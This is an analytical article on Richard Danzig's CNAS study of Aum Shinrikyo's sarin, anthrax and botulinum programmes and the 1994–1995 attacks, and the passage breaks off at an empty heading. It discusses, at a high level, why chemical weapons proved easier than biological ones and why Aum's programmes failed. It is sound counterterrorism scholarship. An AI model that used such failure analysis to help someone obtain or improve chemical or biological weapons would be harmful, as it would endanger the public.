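# Richard Danzig's study of Aum Shinrikyo's chemical and biological weapons programmes

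## The Tokyo attack and how the study was made

Aum Shinrikyo (Aum) was a Japanese religious group whose members attacked the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 with sarin, a lethal nerve agent. In the years before, the group had run a chemical weapons programme and a biological one that apparently never hurt anybody. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published a study of both programmes, *Aum Shinrikyo*, in July 2011 and a second edition in December 2012. Richard Danzig, who had been Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, led the work. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2011) drew largely on interviews with and letters from the group's former leaders, several of them on death row.

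In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, a scholar of weapons proliferation, counts only two known attempts by anyone other than a state to make and spread anthrax bacteria or any airborne biological weapon: Aum's, and the anthrax letters that reached American media offices and Congress in 2001. Bleek worked on the early stages of Danzig's research and so is not a wholly independent judge of it.

### From yoga school to apocalyptic movement

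Aum's founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, came from a poor family in southern Japan and had very limited sight. He moved to Tokyo in 1977 and made a living from acupuncture and herbal remedies. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, he opened a yoga and meditation group with fifteen followers in 1984. He took the name Shoko Asahara, and in 1987 renamed the group Aum Shinrikyo. By then some disciples had left their families to live as monastics. Asahara was already warning of a catastrophe, but taught that Aum could prevent it if enough people reached enlightenment.

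According to Bleek, the group grew from about 4,000 members in 1989 to about 10,000 in Japan by 1995. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo* gives a 1995 figure of 40,000 worldwide, but that was Aum's own claim.

The first death was an accident in the autumn of 1988, when a follower, Terayuki Majima, died during ascetic exercises that Asahara had ordered. The leaders secretly disposed of the body to avoid a scandal. Shuji Taguchi, who had taken part in the cover-up, lost faith and decided to leave and speak out, and early in 1989 Asahara had him killed. That November members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for the families of Aum's followers, together with his wife and infant son. Asahara justified such killings as a kindness to the victim, using a doctrine he called *poa*, by which a spiritually advanced person could help the dead towards a better rebirth. Aum denied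 any part in the Sakamotos' disappearance, and the truth came out only when members confessed in the summer of 1995.

About a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out these crimes themselves. Bleek argues that each crime made the next one easier and made leaving harder, since everyone involved was now guilty. This left later researchers with few people who knew much about the weapons, and many of them were eventually sentenced to death.

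Late in 1989 Aum formed a political party, and all 25 of its candidates lost in the parliamentary election of February 1990. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012) record in the second edition of *Aum Shinrikyo* that Asahara won 1,783 of about 500,000 votes. The press had mocked the campaign, and Asahara blamed a conspiracy. At a seminar on the island of Ishigaki that spring, he told his followers that the world had rejected its chance of salvation, that only they would survive what was coming, and that those who rejected Aum deserved punishment. Aum began work on biological weapons at about the same time.

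Bleek sees the election defeat as the apparent trigger for Aum's shift from trying to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it. The timing fits, but Aum had deliberately killed four people before the election. The defeat can therefore explain why Asahara turned on the public at large, but hardly why his disciples were ready to kill. The World Religions and Spirituality Project gives more weight to pressures that had been building since 1988: too few converts, quarrels with neighbours and families, a hostile press, and a leader who beat disciples for making slow progress.

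### The attack and the questions it left

By March 1995 the police were preparing to raid Aum's premises, and on 18 March Asahara learned of the plan. Two days later, during the Monday rush hour, five members released sarin on trains on three subway lines that meet at Kasumigaseki, the government ministry district.

Danzig and colleagues put the toll at 13 dead and about 6,000 treated. Other counts differ slightly. The Council on Foreign Relations, following the US State Department, gives 12 dead and an estimated 6,000 who sought medical attention. *The Risk of Religious Freedom* (Sakurai 2006) gives 12 dead and more than 5,500 injured. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes 2011) quotes the newspaper columnist David Ignatius, who gave 13 deaths and 6,252 injuries. Some of these sources count injuries, while others count people who sought or received treatment, some of whom may have been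 unhurt.

Police raided Aum Shinrikyo on 22 March and made hundreds of arrests. Courts later convicted more than a hundred members and sentenced thirteen to death. The prosecutions revealed only part of the weapons programmes, because the police mainly gathered what they needed for the sarin trials and the accused did not cooperate fully in court. Prosecutors had to show who made and released the sarin, but they did not need to explain why a different weapon had failed two years earlier.

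The biological programme went almost unexamined. Bleek writes that key members had apparently never answered detailed questions about it, because the authorities cared more about the chemical programme, which had produced casualties. Asahara and Hideo Murai, a leader at the centre of the weapons work, were among the people best placed to explain the whole effort. But an attacker stabbed Murai to death in public in Tokyo in April 1995, and Asahara blamed his disciples and gave the court no account of his motives.

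### Seven authors and twenty-five interviews

Danzig told VICE that the idea for the study came from the debate after 11 September 2001 over whether terrorists could build weapons of mass destruction. That debate was hypothetical, but Aum had actually tried. Danzig needed the Japanese government's help to reach the imprisoned members, and it is unclear whether any outside analyst had asked for it before. He hoped his record in American national security would persuade Japanese officials to pass on a request for interviews. They did, and some of the prisoners agreed. Danzig began in 2008, and a larger team went back in 2010. The Sloan Foundation, an American charity, later paid for a Japanese translation and for the further interviews behind the second edition.

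The study has seven authors, and CNAS (2011) listed the posts of five when it released the first edition. Danzig chaired the CNAS board. Marc Sageman advised the US Army's deputy chief of staff on the "insider threat", the danger an organisation faces from its own people. Terrance Leighton was a senior scientist at the Children's Hospital Oakland Research Institute and chief scientist at Science Applications International Corporation, a contractor. Lloyd Hough assessed foreign technology at Battelle, a research organisation, and Zachary Hosford was a research associate at CNAS. CNAS did not name the two Japanese authors in its press release. They were Hidemi Yuki, a former expert with the United Nations committee on sanctions against al-Qaida and the Taliban, and Rui Kotani, a researcher in international affairs whose subjects included counterterrorism. Sageman and Danzig discuss Aum as an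 organisation and its turn to violence in the film of the launch event, CNAS's *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011).

The second edition lists 25 interviews, all held in Tokyo between 21 April 2008 and 1 May 2012. Eleven were with Masami Tsuchiya, the chemist who had made sarin for Aum, and nine with Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor who had worked on the biological programme. Two were with Fumihiro Joyu, who was not in prison. Joyu had run Aum's Moscow branch, led the group after Asahara's arrest and founded an offshoot in 2007. The other three were with Kiyohide Hayakawa, a member named Noda and one unnamed person. The edition also lists 31 letters and papers, 22 of them from Nakagawa.

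The study therefore relies heavily on two men, Tsuchiya and Nakagawa, who had both been deeply committed to Aum. DOAM's *Aum Shinrikyo's Power of Persuasion* recounts that Tsuchiya's family confined him a few years before the subway attack in the hope of getting him out of the group. A man who has helped more than thirty people leave Aum spent up to ten hours a day talking to him, but Tsuchiya stayed impassive and went back. Nakagawa was Asahara's personal doctor and one of the murderers of the Sakamoto family.

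### How far the testimony can be trusted

Prison interviews lasted an hour at most, and at first only thirty minutes. The team could not record them, and only two of its members spoke Japanese. The two main witnesses, Tsuchiya and Nakagawa, spoke to the team for a combined total of at most twenty hours, much of it through an interpreter, about events up to two decades old. Danzig and colleagues thought many of their sources were candid, but they warn of memory gaps, errors and each person's incomplete knowledge of the whole.

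Letters made up for some of this, because Nakagawa could take his time and write at length. In February and March 2011 he also sent corrections to drafts of the study. As a participant, he could catch mistakes that no outsider would notice. But once he had read the drafts, his agreement with them no longer counted as independent support for what other members had said.

Self-justification may also have shaped the prisoners' accounts, since former members had an obvious motive to say that they had only followed orders. Danzig and colleagues point out that the prisoners were speaking long after their convictions, when they had little left to gain, and that they often admitted responsibility. Nakagawa's answers about remorse show how hard it is to judge. Danzig recalled to VICE that Nakagawa described great anguish over the Sakamoto murders. Nakagawa said that Asahara responded by shutting him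 in a small cell for a month with videos of Asahara preaching, and that he never thought about the matter again. Asked whether he had felt remorse over the subway attack, he said that unfortunately he had not, an answer that was unlikely to make him look better. Yet in a statement published in 1996, which the World Religions and Spirituality Project cites, Nakagawa said that he had felt elated when Asahara chose him for the Sakamoto killing. He could have felt both elation at the order and anguish after the killing, but someone who heard only the later account would get a milder picture.

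The same worry applies to one of the study's conclusions. Danzig and colleagues hold that Aum's strict hierarchy distorted its weapons work, but a follower looking for an excuse would also blame the hierarchy. The conclusion may still be right, but evidence from outside the interviews, such as what Aum built and how its attacks turned out, should count for more here than the prisoners' own explanations.

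The largest gap in the interviews is Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological programme and refused to talk. Many other prisoners were also unwilling, and the rules on condemned prisoners prevented some interviews in any case. The study therefore has weaker evidence on the biological programme, where the authors had most to add. They were able to question the chief chemist eleven times about the chemical programme, but for the biological programme they depended on people who had worked beside or under Endo, and who may not have known what he knew or why he made his choices.

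### What the second edition changed, and what both left out

Even the stronger half contained an error. Aum had built a factory, Satyan 7, to make sarin on an industrial scale. In the first edition, Danzig and his co-authors wrote that the mass-production method had yielded a small amount. They withdrew this in the second edition, having found that Aum had made considerable quantities in the laboratory and none in the factory.

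The difference matters because a factory that yields a little sarin seems to need only time to make more, whereas Satyan 7 had never worked at all. Other accounts had credited Aum with far greater capacity than the first edition did. The Council on Foreign Relations, citing the US Centers for Disease Control, says Aum could make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, which is hard to reconcile with a factory that made nothing. Danzig and his colleagues made their mistake even though they had access to Tsuchiya, so their account of Endo's programme calls for even more caution.

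In both editions the authors also took advice on what was safe to print, then blurred or omitted technical details that might help terrorists. This problem is particular to the study of failure, because an exact account of why a weapons programme went wrong is close to a list of what the next group should do differently. The omissions mean that outside specialists cannot fully check the authors' technical judgements from the published text.

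### After the executions

That trust matters more now because most of the interviews cannot be repeated. Japan hanged Asahara and six of his followers, including Nakagawa and Hayakawa, on 6 July 2018, and the remaining six condemned members on 26 July. Tsuchiya and Endo were also among the thirteen, and the Cult Education Institute's *30 Years After Sarin Attack* notes that Endo was 58 when he was executed. Of the 25 interviews in the second edition, 21 were with men who are now dead. Later researchers cannot ask these men new questions or check their exact words, since no recordings exist. Endo's own account of the biological programme is also lost.

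Mori (2018), in *The Aum Shinrikyō Executions and a Society in Denial*, sees a wider loss and argues that the motive for the subway attack itself remains unknown. Mori had interviewed six of the condemned, including Nakagawa and Hayakawa. The men who released the sarin had all received the order through Murai, not directly from Asahara. Another senior member, Yoshihiro Inoue, testified that he and Asahara had planned the attack to head off the police investigation, but later retracted this. Mori believes that Asahara had suffered a mental collapse by the time of the trial, and that the state should have treated him and then made him explain himself. Critics replied that Asahara was faking, or would never have told the truth even if he had recovered. The common explanation, that Asahara hoped to stop the police raids, fits the dates well, but it now has to rest on those dates and second-hand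 testimony.

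## What Aum attempted between 1990 and 1995

Aum's interest in biological weapons began with a plan to murder one man, the lawyer Sakamoto. When Asahara decided in the autumn of 1989 that Sakamoto should die, he asked his disciples which poison was the strongest. Murai reportedly answered botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison that paralyses the nerves. Aum had none, so its members killed Sakamoto and his family by other means. *オウム真理教*, the Japanese text of the second edition (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), records that Nakagawa first heard talk of the toxin while the group was planning this murder. After the election defeat of February 1990, Asahara wanted to use the toxin on the public, and he told Murai, Endo, Hayakawa and another leader, Tomomitsu Niimi, to get the bacterium that makes it.

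### Botulinum and the first halt, 1990

That spring Aum produced about 450 metric tons of liquid, by the study's estimate, and sent out three trucks to release it. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) lists the targets as two American naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religious group. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, including members who accidentally exposed themselves, and the police noticed nothing.

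Other evidence suggests that the liquid was harmless. One member slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. Nakagawa tested it on mice and found no toxic effect, although some of the mice died, which he thought left room for doubt.

The releases came at about the same time as the Ishigaki seminar. In a sermon on 11 March, Asahara had predicted that a great misfortune, such as a natural disaster, a nuclear explosion or a biological attack, would soon strike ordinary people. He then urged his followers to come to Ishigaki to escape it. The attack failed, but the seminar drew about 1,000 people, many of whom became monastics. Danzig and colleagues think Asahara was pursuing both violence and ordinary religious growth at this point.

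Aum's growth led to the first interruption of its weapons work. The group needed more room, and in May 1990 Hayakawa used a front company to buy land in Namino, a village in southern Japan. That autumn, police arrested three Aum leaders for fraud over a land purchase. According to Bleek, the police did not know that Aum was building chemical weapons facilities on the new land. One senior member recalled that the leaders took the arrests to mean a raid was imminent, and Aum dismantled both its chemical and its biological facilities.

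Sources disagree about how much weapons work Aum had under way before the halt and how long the halt lasted. A 1995 chronology by US Senate staff, published by the Federation of American Scientists, dates the start of Aum's chemical research to 1993. If Bleek is right about the building work, Aum had chemical ambitions three years earlier, and an ordinary land case set them back. Bleek dates the revival of the biological programme to 1992, but the World Religions and Spirituality Project describes Aum setting up secret laboratories from 1991 onwards. The halt may therefore have been shorter, or less complete, than Bleek's account suggests.

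In October 1992 Aum sent what it called a medical mission to Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, to look for the Ebola virus. Nothing suggests that it found any. Bleek believes Aum dabbled in several biological agents but seriously tried to obtain and release only two, botulinum toxin and anthrax.

### Anthrax over Kameido, 1993

Bleek finds no outside event that explains why Asahara turned to anthrax in 1992, and attributes the decision to Asahara's whims. By mid-1993 Aum was producing the bacterium in quantity, though it had no evidence that its strain could make anyone ill. Members released it from the roof of an Aum building in Kameido, a residential district of Tokyo.

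*The Kameido Anthrax Incident* (2019), a forensic case study, describes how investigators pieced the episode together years later. It reports that residents complained to the local health authorities about foul smells on 29 and 30 June 1993. The Senate staff chronology puts the number of complainants at about 100. Police visited and took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. The public did not learn what Aum had released until May 1996, from evidence in Asahara's trial.

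Some birds and pets in the neighbourhood apparently died, but no one has established why. Surveys found no related human illness, and several members who had breathed in the material also stayed well. Aum then released more of it from a truck. When that harmed nobody either, members changed the form of the material and tried again in Tokyo.

### Why the strain was harmless

In 1999 and 2000, Paul Keim, a geneticist at Northern Arizona University, and his colleagues tested bacteria from the samples. The bacteria belonged to a strain used to vaccinate animals, which explained why nobody had fallen ill. This is the firmest fact about the biological programme because it does not depend on anyone's memory, but it does not explain why a group that wanted mass death released a vaccine strain.

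The usual explanation is that Aum wanted a dangerous strain and got the wrong one through incompetence, perhaps because of a clerical error. Other analysts have suggested that the release was only a rehearsal, or that somebody inside Aum sabotaged the work. A rehearsal would explain the harmless strain, but people who expected no casualties would have had little reason to change the material when there were none. Bleek mentions the sabotage theory but gives no evidence for it.

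Danzig and his co-authors propose that the people on the project knew they had a vaccine strain and believed Endo could make it lethal. Two senior Aum members told Danzig's team so, and genetic evidence of the strain's probable origin fits the account of how Endo obtained it. Such confidence in Endo would be understandable, since he had done postgraduate research in virology and Asahara trusted him.

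The rest is conjecture, because the genetic evidence can help show where the bacteria came from but not what Endo meant to do with them. No concrete evidence shows that he had everything his supposed plan required, and Bleek judges that the task was almost certainly beyond Aum's members in any case. Endo, the one man who could have confirmed or denied the plan, refused to be interviewed. The authors' explanation fits the testimony better than a clerical error does, but it holds only if Endo had convinced himself, or at least his colleagues, that he had succeeded.

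Aum then went back to botulinum toxin. From 1993 its members used small amounts in attempts on individuals, and on 15 March 1995 they tried it at a subway station. Every attempt failed. Asahara's explanation was that Americans had deliberately exaggerated the danger of biological terrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

### From laboratory to factory

By then Aum had a working weapon, sarin. Tsuchiya, who had a master's degree in chemistry, became a monastic in September 1991 and spent the following year mainly on religious practice. He made sarin in the laboratory in 1993. The World Religions and Spirituality Project partly credits Endo. Asahara began to mention sarin in his sermons, and Aum composed songs praising it as a sacred object.

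Aum may have tested the sarin on sheep at a remote ranch in Western Australia in 1993. Schreiber (2026), in *Could the Aum Supreme Truth's deadly attack on the Tokyo subway have been averted?*, reports the test as fact, but Danzig and colleagues end their heading for the episode with a question mark.

The first human targets were people Asahara regarded as enemies. Late in 1993 Aum twice tried to kill Daisaku Ikeda, the leader of Soka Gakkai, a much larger Buddhist movement. Both attempts failed, and in the second the sarin nearly killed Niimi, one of the attackers. In May 1994 members tried to kill Taro Takimoto, a lawyer who helped people leave Aum, but he survived.

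Aum also made small amounts of other chemical weapons, including VX, another nerve agent. Japanese courts found that members killed a man with VX in Osaka in December 1994, so Bleek is not quite right to write that all of Aum's attempts to assassinate people with these other agents failed.

*Aum Shinrikyō* (2018), a chronology from the Japanese website Nippon.com, dates the start of work on Satyan 7, the sarin factory at Aum's commune in Kamikuishiki, near Mount Fuji, to the autumn of 1993. About 100 people worked there, and the estimated cost was $30 million. An accident stopped work in the summer of 1994, and that autumn Aum tried without success to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers to restart it.

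Although Satyan 7 never produced any sarin, Nakagawa told Danzig's team that Aum would have achieved mass production within a few more years. He had worked in the programme, and the people running it had already made sarin on a small scale. But he was a doctor, not an engineer, and he was guessing about a plant that had been idle for months before the police raid.

### Matsumoto, June 1994

Aum was able to kill people without the factory. On the night of 27 June 1994, its members released sarin in a residential part of Matsumoto, a city in the mountains north-west of Tokyo. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo: once and future threat?*, writes that Aum chose the neighbourhood because the three judges in a case over land it had bought all lived in a dormitory there. Aum had bought the land, which was in Matsumoto, in June 1991. In May 1992 the previous owner's lawyer asked a court to cancel the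 sale because Aum had used a dummy company to buy it. The judges were due to rule in the summer of 1994.

All three judges survived, two with mild symptoms and the third after going to hospital. The court postponed its ruling indefinitely, so Aum got the delay it had presumably wanted. The attack killed eight of the judges' neighbours, by Danzig and colleagues' count. Some sources give seven because the eighth victim died only in 2008, after fourteen years of illness.

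The figures for the injured differ much more. The Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* gives 140, while Schreiber says that the gas sickened more than 600 people. The lower figure comes from criminal trial records and counts the victims named in the case, so it is a poor guide to how many people the gas affected.

Local police at first suspected Yoshiyuki Kono, the resident who had raised the alarm and whose wife lay in a coma. He kept chemicals at home, though nobody could have made sarin from them. The attack was far more successful than any of Aum's biological releases, and Aum escaped public blame for it for several months.

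### The last weeks

Schreiber reports that within a month of the attack, police in Nagano, the prefecture that includes Matsumoto, had traced chemical purchases to an Aum front company. In early October 1994, a detective disguised as a hiker picking wild plants collected soil around Aum's buildings at Kamikuishiki. By mid-November, government chemists had found traces of sarin in it. Police forces from several prefectures met in secret and agreed to search Aum's premises at the same time.

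While the police were still preparing a raid, the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* printed the soil results on its front page on 1 January 1995. Aum denied everything and claimed that its enemies had been spraying sarin on its commune. Its leaders also destroyed their sarin stockpile. This was the second time that fear of a raid had made Aum give up weapons work.

Asahara was not backing down, despite the destruction. In a magazine circulating in early January, Aum formally declared war on a "world shadow government", which it identified with the Jews. It also listed fourteen Japanese and foreign enemies, including Emperor Akihito and Ikeda.

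On 28 February Aum members abducted Kiyoshi Kariya, whose wealthy sister had belonged to the group. Sources disagree about whether the kidnappers wanted his money or his sister's whereabouts. According to *Aum Shinrikyō*, he died from an overdose of anaesthetic at Kamikuishiki and his captors destroyed the body. In March the police and the press linked Aum to his disappearance.

A weekly magazine that went on sale on 16 March quoted a security official who expected a major raid on Aum after the coming elections, probably by early May. The police actually planned to raid on 22 March. When Asahara learned on 18 March that a raid was close, he ordered his followers to prepare sarin for an attack on Tokyo. Their stockpile was gone, so they hurriedly made a new supply and released it on the subway on the morning of 20 March. That Monday fell between a weekend and a public holiday, and Schreiber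 points out that the trains were emptier than usual because many office workers had taken the day off.

Japan's Ministry of Justice accepts the common explanation that Asahara wanted to prevent the raid. If so, he failed, because the police went in as planned. The journalist David Kaplan, who co-wrote a book about Aum, told Schreiber that the authorities had "failed at almost every turn", ignoring complaints of fraud, kidnapping and murder for years. The soil results support part of that charge, since they gave the police physical evidence of sarin at Kamikuishiki four months before the subway attack. The *Yomiuri* report then gave Aum more than eleven weeks' warning that the police had this evidence.

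## How the study explains success and failure

As far as anyone knows, Aum's biological releases harmed nobody, while its sarin killed about twenty people in Matsumoto and Tokyo. Danzig and colleagues draw ten findings from this record. The central one is that chemical weapons were more accessible to Aum than biological weapons, and they give four general reasons for this. Most of the others concern how Aum's leaders ran the group and reacted to accidents, failures and the police.

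### Why chemistry was easier

The argument starts from a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge is what someone can learn from books, papers and written instructions. Tacit knowledge is skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words, like a baker's sense of when dough is ready. Danzig and his co-authors argue that chemical weapons depend more on explicit knowledge and biological weapons more on tacit knowledge. According to CNAS, Danzig said at the launch of the first edition that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while an appropriately trained chemist can "follow the recipe".

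Chemical work also depends on tacit skill, but universities teach that skill to large numbers of chemistry students through years of laboratory practice. The difference between chemical and biological weapons is therefore one of degree, and it depends partly on how many people have the right background.

The authors similarly say that the engineering skills needed for chemical production are more common than those needed for biological production. Aum's history supports this only weakly, since the group never got Satyan 7 to work and looked to Russia for engineers. Such skills can be common in an industrial country but missing from a religious group that prefers to rely on its own followers.

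Materials for the chemical programme were also easier to get. Industry trades chemicals in bulk, but not dangerous bacteria. Bleek reports that Aum avoided legitimate collections of bacteria because it feared that an order could be traced. Buying chemicals carried the same risk. Detectives in Nagano linked purchases to an Aum front company within a month of the Matsumoto attack, but by then the sarin had killed seven people.

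Finally, a group can tell sooner whether a chemical weapon works. After sarin nearly killed Niimi during the second attempt on Ikeda, the group had little doubt about what Tsuchiya had made. The biological programme never produced such a clear result, even in Nakagawa's tests on mice. Infections take time to appear, so a group waiting for news of an outbreak cannot easily tell whether the attack has failed or people have yet to fall ill.

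Slow feedback also makes tacit knowledge harder to acquire, because people learn a practical skill by seeing the results of each attempt. Aum's members could therefore work with bacteria for years without improving much.

According to CNAS, the study found that Aum also struggled to release its biological material effectively. Bleek ranks spreading an agent as the second obstacle to biological terrorism, after obtaining a dangerous one. It is impossible to tell from Aum's biological attacks how much this difficulty mattered, because the material was apparently harmless before its release.

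### The chemist and the virologist

A simpler explanation is that Aum had an able chemist, Tsuchiya, and an unsuitable biologist, Endo. Tsuchiya was working in his own field, but Endo was a virologist in charge of work on bacteria, and Bleek notes that he lacked tacit knowledge of how to handle them. On this view, the outcome reflects the two men's abilities and reveals little about the two kinds of weapon.

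Danzig and colleagues accept that the difference in skill mattered, but they attribute the outcome to general factors rather than to accident. The way Aum found these two specialists makes that position easier to defend. Its leaders chose whichever believers came closest to the job. Such a search will often find someone good if the skill is common, but if it is rare, the group will probably have to settle for someone less suited to the work, as Aum did with a virologist.

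The World Religions and Spirituality Project partly credits Endo with Aum's sarin, which also counts against the idea that he was simply incompetent. If he did contribute, the same man helped the chemical programme succeed and led the biological programme that failed, as the general explanation would predict. But it is unclear how much he did, and Danzig's team knew much more about Tsuchiya's abilities than about Endo's because Endo refused to be interviewed.

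Each programme had only one leading scientist, so Aum's history alone cannot separate the effect of the scientist from the effect of the weapon. That would take evidence from other groups, and very few have tried to make such weapons. Danzig and his co-authors acknowledge this difficulty, calling Aum idiosyncratic and offering their findings as hypotheses about other groups. CNAS was bolder when it announced the first edition, promising observations with "wide-ranging applications for terrorist groups worldwide".

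### Difficulty, bungling and luck

Analysts have drawn opposite lessons from the biological programme's failure. Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took it as a sign that biological weapons are hard for terrorists to make, since Aum failed despite impressive resources and dedicated people. Steven Bucci of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, reviewed Danzig's study in *A Retrospective Look at Chem Bio Terrorism* (Security Debrief, 2011) and concluded that only luck and Aum's strange internal dynamics had several times prevented a far deadlier attack.

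Bleek, who helped with the study's early research but not with drafting the final paper, takes a middle position. He thinks Aum struggled as much because of its own bungling as because biological weapons are inherently difficult, so a more competent group might do better.

Aum's history has plenty of examples of bungling. Members were fascinated by plasma guns that could destroy human bodies and by mirrors several miles wide that would float in space. Some went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's archive for writings on machines that could cause earthquakes. Aum also bought land in Australia to prospect for uranium for nuclear weapons. Bleek describes a group with a short attention span that gave too little thought to technical problems, both when it bought conventional arms and when it worked on biological weapons.

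But the group that made the sarin had the same leader and the same enthusiasm for science fiction. Bungling can explain why Aum did badly in general, but it cannot by itself explain why only one of the two programmes produced a working weapon. Explaining that requires a difference between the programmes, either in the weapons or in the people working on them.

Bleek's account also gives a reason to doubt Bucci's emphasis on luck. He calls the biological failure overdetermined, meaning that any one of several obstacles could have stopped the attacks. If so, a single lucky break would not have enabled Aum to cause mass death by disease. Bucci's point fits the chemical programme better, since the group had working sarin and destroyed its stockpile less than three months before the subway attack.

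### Trusted insiders and the power of rank

Danzig and colleagues trace some of the bungling to secrecy. Aum's leaders chose the heads of the weapons programmes from a small circle of trusted believers, so a virologist ended up running a bacterial programme. Secrecy also made second opinions hard to get, because anyone who gave one would have to know what the work was for. Senior members even did routine jobs themselves, and CNAS mentions that they drove trucks. Ordinary followers helped staff the production sites, and Bleek thinks they often didn't know what they were helping to make.

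Secrecy also had advantages for Aum, and helped to hide the Kameido release for years. The attempt to recruit Russian engineers for Satyan 7 suggests that the leaders would look outside the group when they felt they had to, but only after spending heavily on the plant.

In Aum's inner circle, rank counted for more than competence. Endo's standing came largely from his religious position and his fundraising, and Danzig and his co-authors believe that this standing kept his programme going. Tsuchiya was a quiet junior member with little power, although he had made the only weapon that worked on a large scale. Aum went back to one of Endo's agents, botulinum toxin, even after both had failed.

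In the authors' view, this hierarchy let Asahara start a weapons programme with an order and give it money and people, but it also left him poorly informed about the projects he was funding. CNAS reports that his lieutenants exaggerated the progress of their favourite projects to win his approval.

The prisoners had their own reasons to blame the hierarchy, but Aum's repeated return to a failed weapon fits the study's account whatever their motives. The evidence that the hierarchy held back the chemical programme is weaker. Tsuchiya may have had little influence, yet Aum built a factory to mass-produce the weapon he had made in the laboratory.

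### Accidents and the step to mass killing

Accidents did not deter Aum. Members used sarin in Matsumoto about half a year after it nearly killed Niimi. The man who fell into the botulinum tank stayed well, which gave Aum a reason to doubt its product, but the group did not give up on the toxin. According to CNAS, Danzig told the launch audience that it was striking how the group "kept coming back to this".

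The leaders also met little resistance when they moved from murdering individuals to planning mass murder. According to Danzig and colleagues, Aum persuaded, isolated or killed the few who objected. After the Sakamoto murders, Nakagawa spent a month in a cell, which combined isolation with persuasion and, by his own account, was effective.

Danzig told VICE that a group like Aum creates a closed world in which members have no independent standard for judging what they do. He compared this to British football violence as described in *Among the Thugs*, a book about men who fight at weekends and live respectably during the week. He thought violence itself bound such groups together. Bleek agrees that moral inhibitions seem to have played little part in Aum, but doubts how far this applies to other groups.

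The interviews may make resistance within Aum look rarer than it was. Danzig's team could not talk to objectors whom Aum had killed, and its two main witnesses had stayed committed through the attacks. Former members who left early might have described more hesitation.

### What police pressure achieved

The study, as quoted by CNAS, calls the Japanese police's pursuit of Aum "remarkably lax", but it also finds that occasional police action disrupted the weapons work several times. Danzig and colleagues find that a police visit stopped the release at Kameido, even though the police had no idea what Aum was doing there. The visit did not change the group's aims, and Aum then tried again from a truck.

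Danzig attributed much of this effect to the paranoia of Aum's leaders, who tended to overestimate how much the police knew. Bleek goes further and sees support for a "broken windows" approach to terrorism, the idea that a firm response to minor offences makes serious ones less likely. He thinks the lack of consequences for Aum's early crimes emboldened the group.

The events of 1990 support Danzig, since arrests over a land purchase were enough to make Aum dismantle its weapons facilities. In March 1995, however, Aum hurriedly attacked the subway because it feared a raid. The obvious difference is that Aum had no working weapon in 1990, whereas by 1995 it knew how to make sarin and had already killed with it. Early pressure delayed Aum, but once it could kill, advance knowledge of a raid gave its leaders a reason to strike first.

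### The sheep in Western Australia

The study also finds that outsiders struggle to establish what a weapons programme did, even years after it has ended. Danzig and his co-authors had to correct their account of sarin production between editions, and they could not determine whether Aum had tested sarin on sheep in Australia.

Danzig told VICE that Australian customs officers stopped Aum members carrying chemicals in their baggage in 1993, confiscated some of the chemicals and let the members go. Police later found dead sheep at the remote property the group had used, and the Australian Federal Police concluded that Aum had tested a nerve agent on them. Danzig said there were 29 sheep. An account published by Cult Information and Family Support, an Australian organisation, gives the number as 24 and reports traces of sarin as fact.

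Among the prisoners, Nakagawa called the story an internet rumour and Tsuchiya said he had never heard of it. Danzig and his colleagues could not see the evidence behind the police conclusion and left the question open. Danzig told VICE he could believe the members had gone to Australia to test sarin, but put the claim in the "unknown category". He thought a rumour that they had tested a nuclear bomb there was extremely improbable.

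The physical evidence is hard to weigh against the memories of two prisoners because Danzig's team had only the conclusion of the Australian police. Physical evidence would normally outweigh such memories, as it did when Keim and his colleagues tested samples from Kameido and identified the anthrax strain. Tsuchiya's denial is also hard to weigh. As the chemist who made Aum's sarin, he might be expected to know about a test, but he was a junior member of a very secretive group. Nakagawa was giving his opinion of a story, not describing something he had witnessed.

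If researchers with access to both men could not resolve this, intelligence officers watching an active group from outside would probably know far less. They could easily mistake a working programme for a fantasy, or the reverse.

### Failure as a warning

The authors are most impressed by Aum's persistence. The group wasted money, believed bizarre things and failed repeatedly, but still ended up with a weapon that killed people. The authors conclude that governments should treat a terrorist group's failures as a warning. CNAS reports that Danzig compared the situation to Russian roulette, with cults pursuing one bizarre or sterile idea after another until "one of those chambers turns out to be loaded". Bleek argues more cautiously that failed attacks may be a sign of more successful ones to come.

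The comparison assumes that every attempt has some chance of success. If that chance is p each time and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 5 per cent chance per attempt, a group that tries ten times has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But if p is zero, trying again doesn't improve the group's chances. Aum's anthrax releases probably had no chance of success, because members kept using a harmless strain even as they changed how they used it.

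To succeed, a persistent group must also learn from its failures or turn to a method with a better chance of working. Aum learned little from its biological attacks, and its success came from sarin. Its early failures were a warning because they showed that its leaders wanted to kill large numbers of people and would keep looking for a way. A group also has to survive long enough to find one, which Aum did partly because the police left its early crimes unsolved for years.

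The inference also depends on how often other groups keep trying after early failures. Aum drew researchers' attention because it eventually succeeded. Groups that failed once or twice and gave up would have attracted much less notice, and without some idea of how many there have been, nobody can estimate how often an early failure leads to a later attack.

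## How the study's lessons have been used since 2011

Since 2011, some writers have used Aum to argue that fears of chemical and biological terrorism are exaggerated, and others that governments take the danger too lightly. Not all of them draw on Danzig's study. Peter Bergen, a national security analyst, discusses the group in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, using a BBC article and a 1995 statement by US Senate staff as his sources on Aum. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026) also mentions Aum but not the study. Bleek, however, worked directly from the study.

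### Thirteen deaths, two readings

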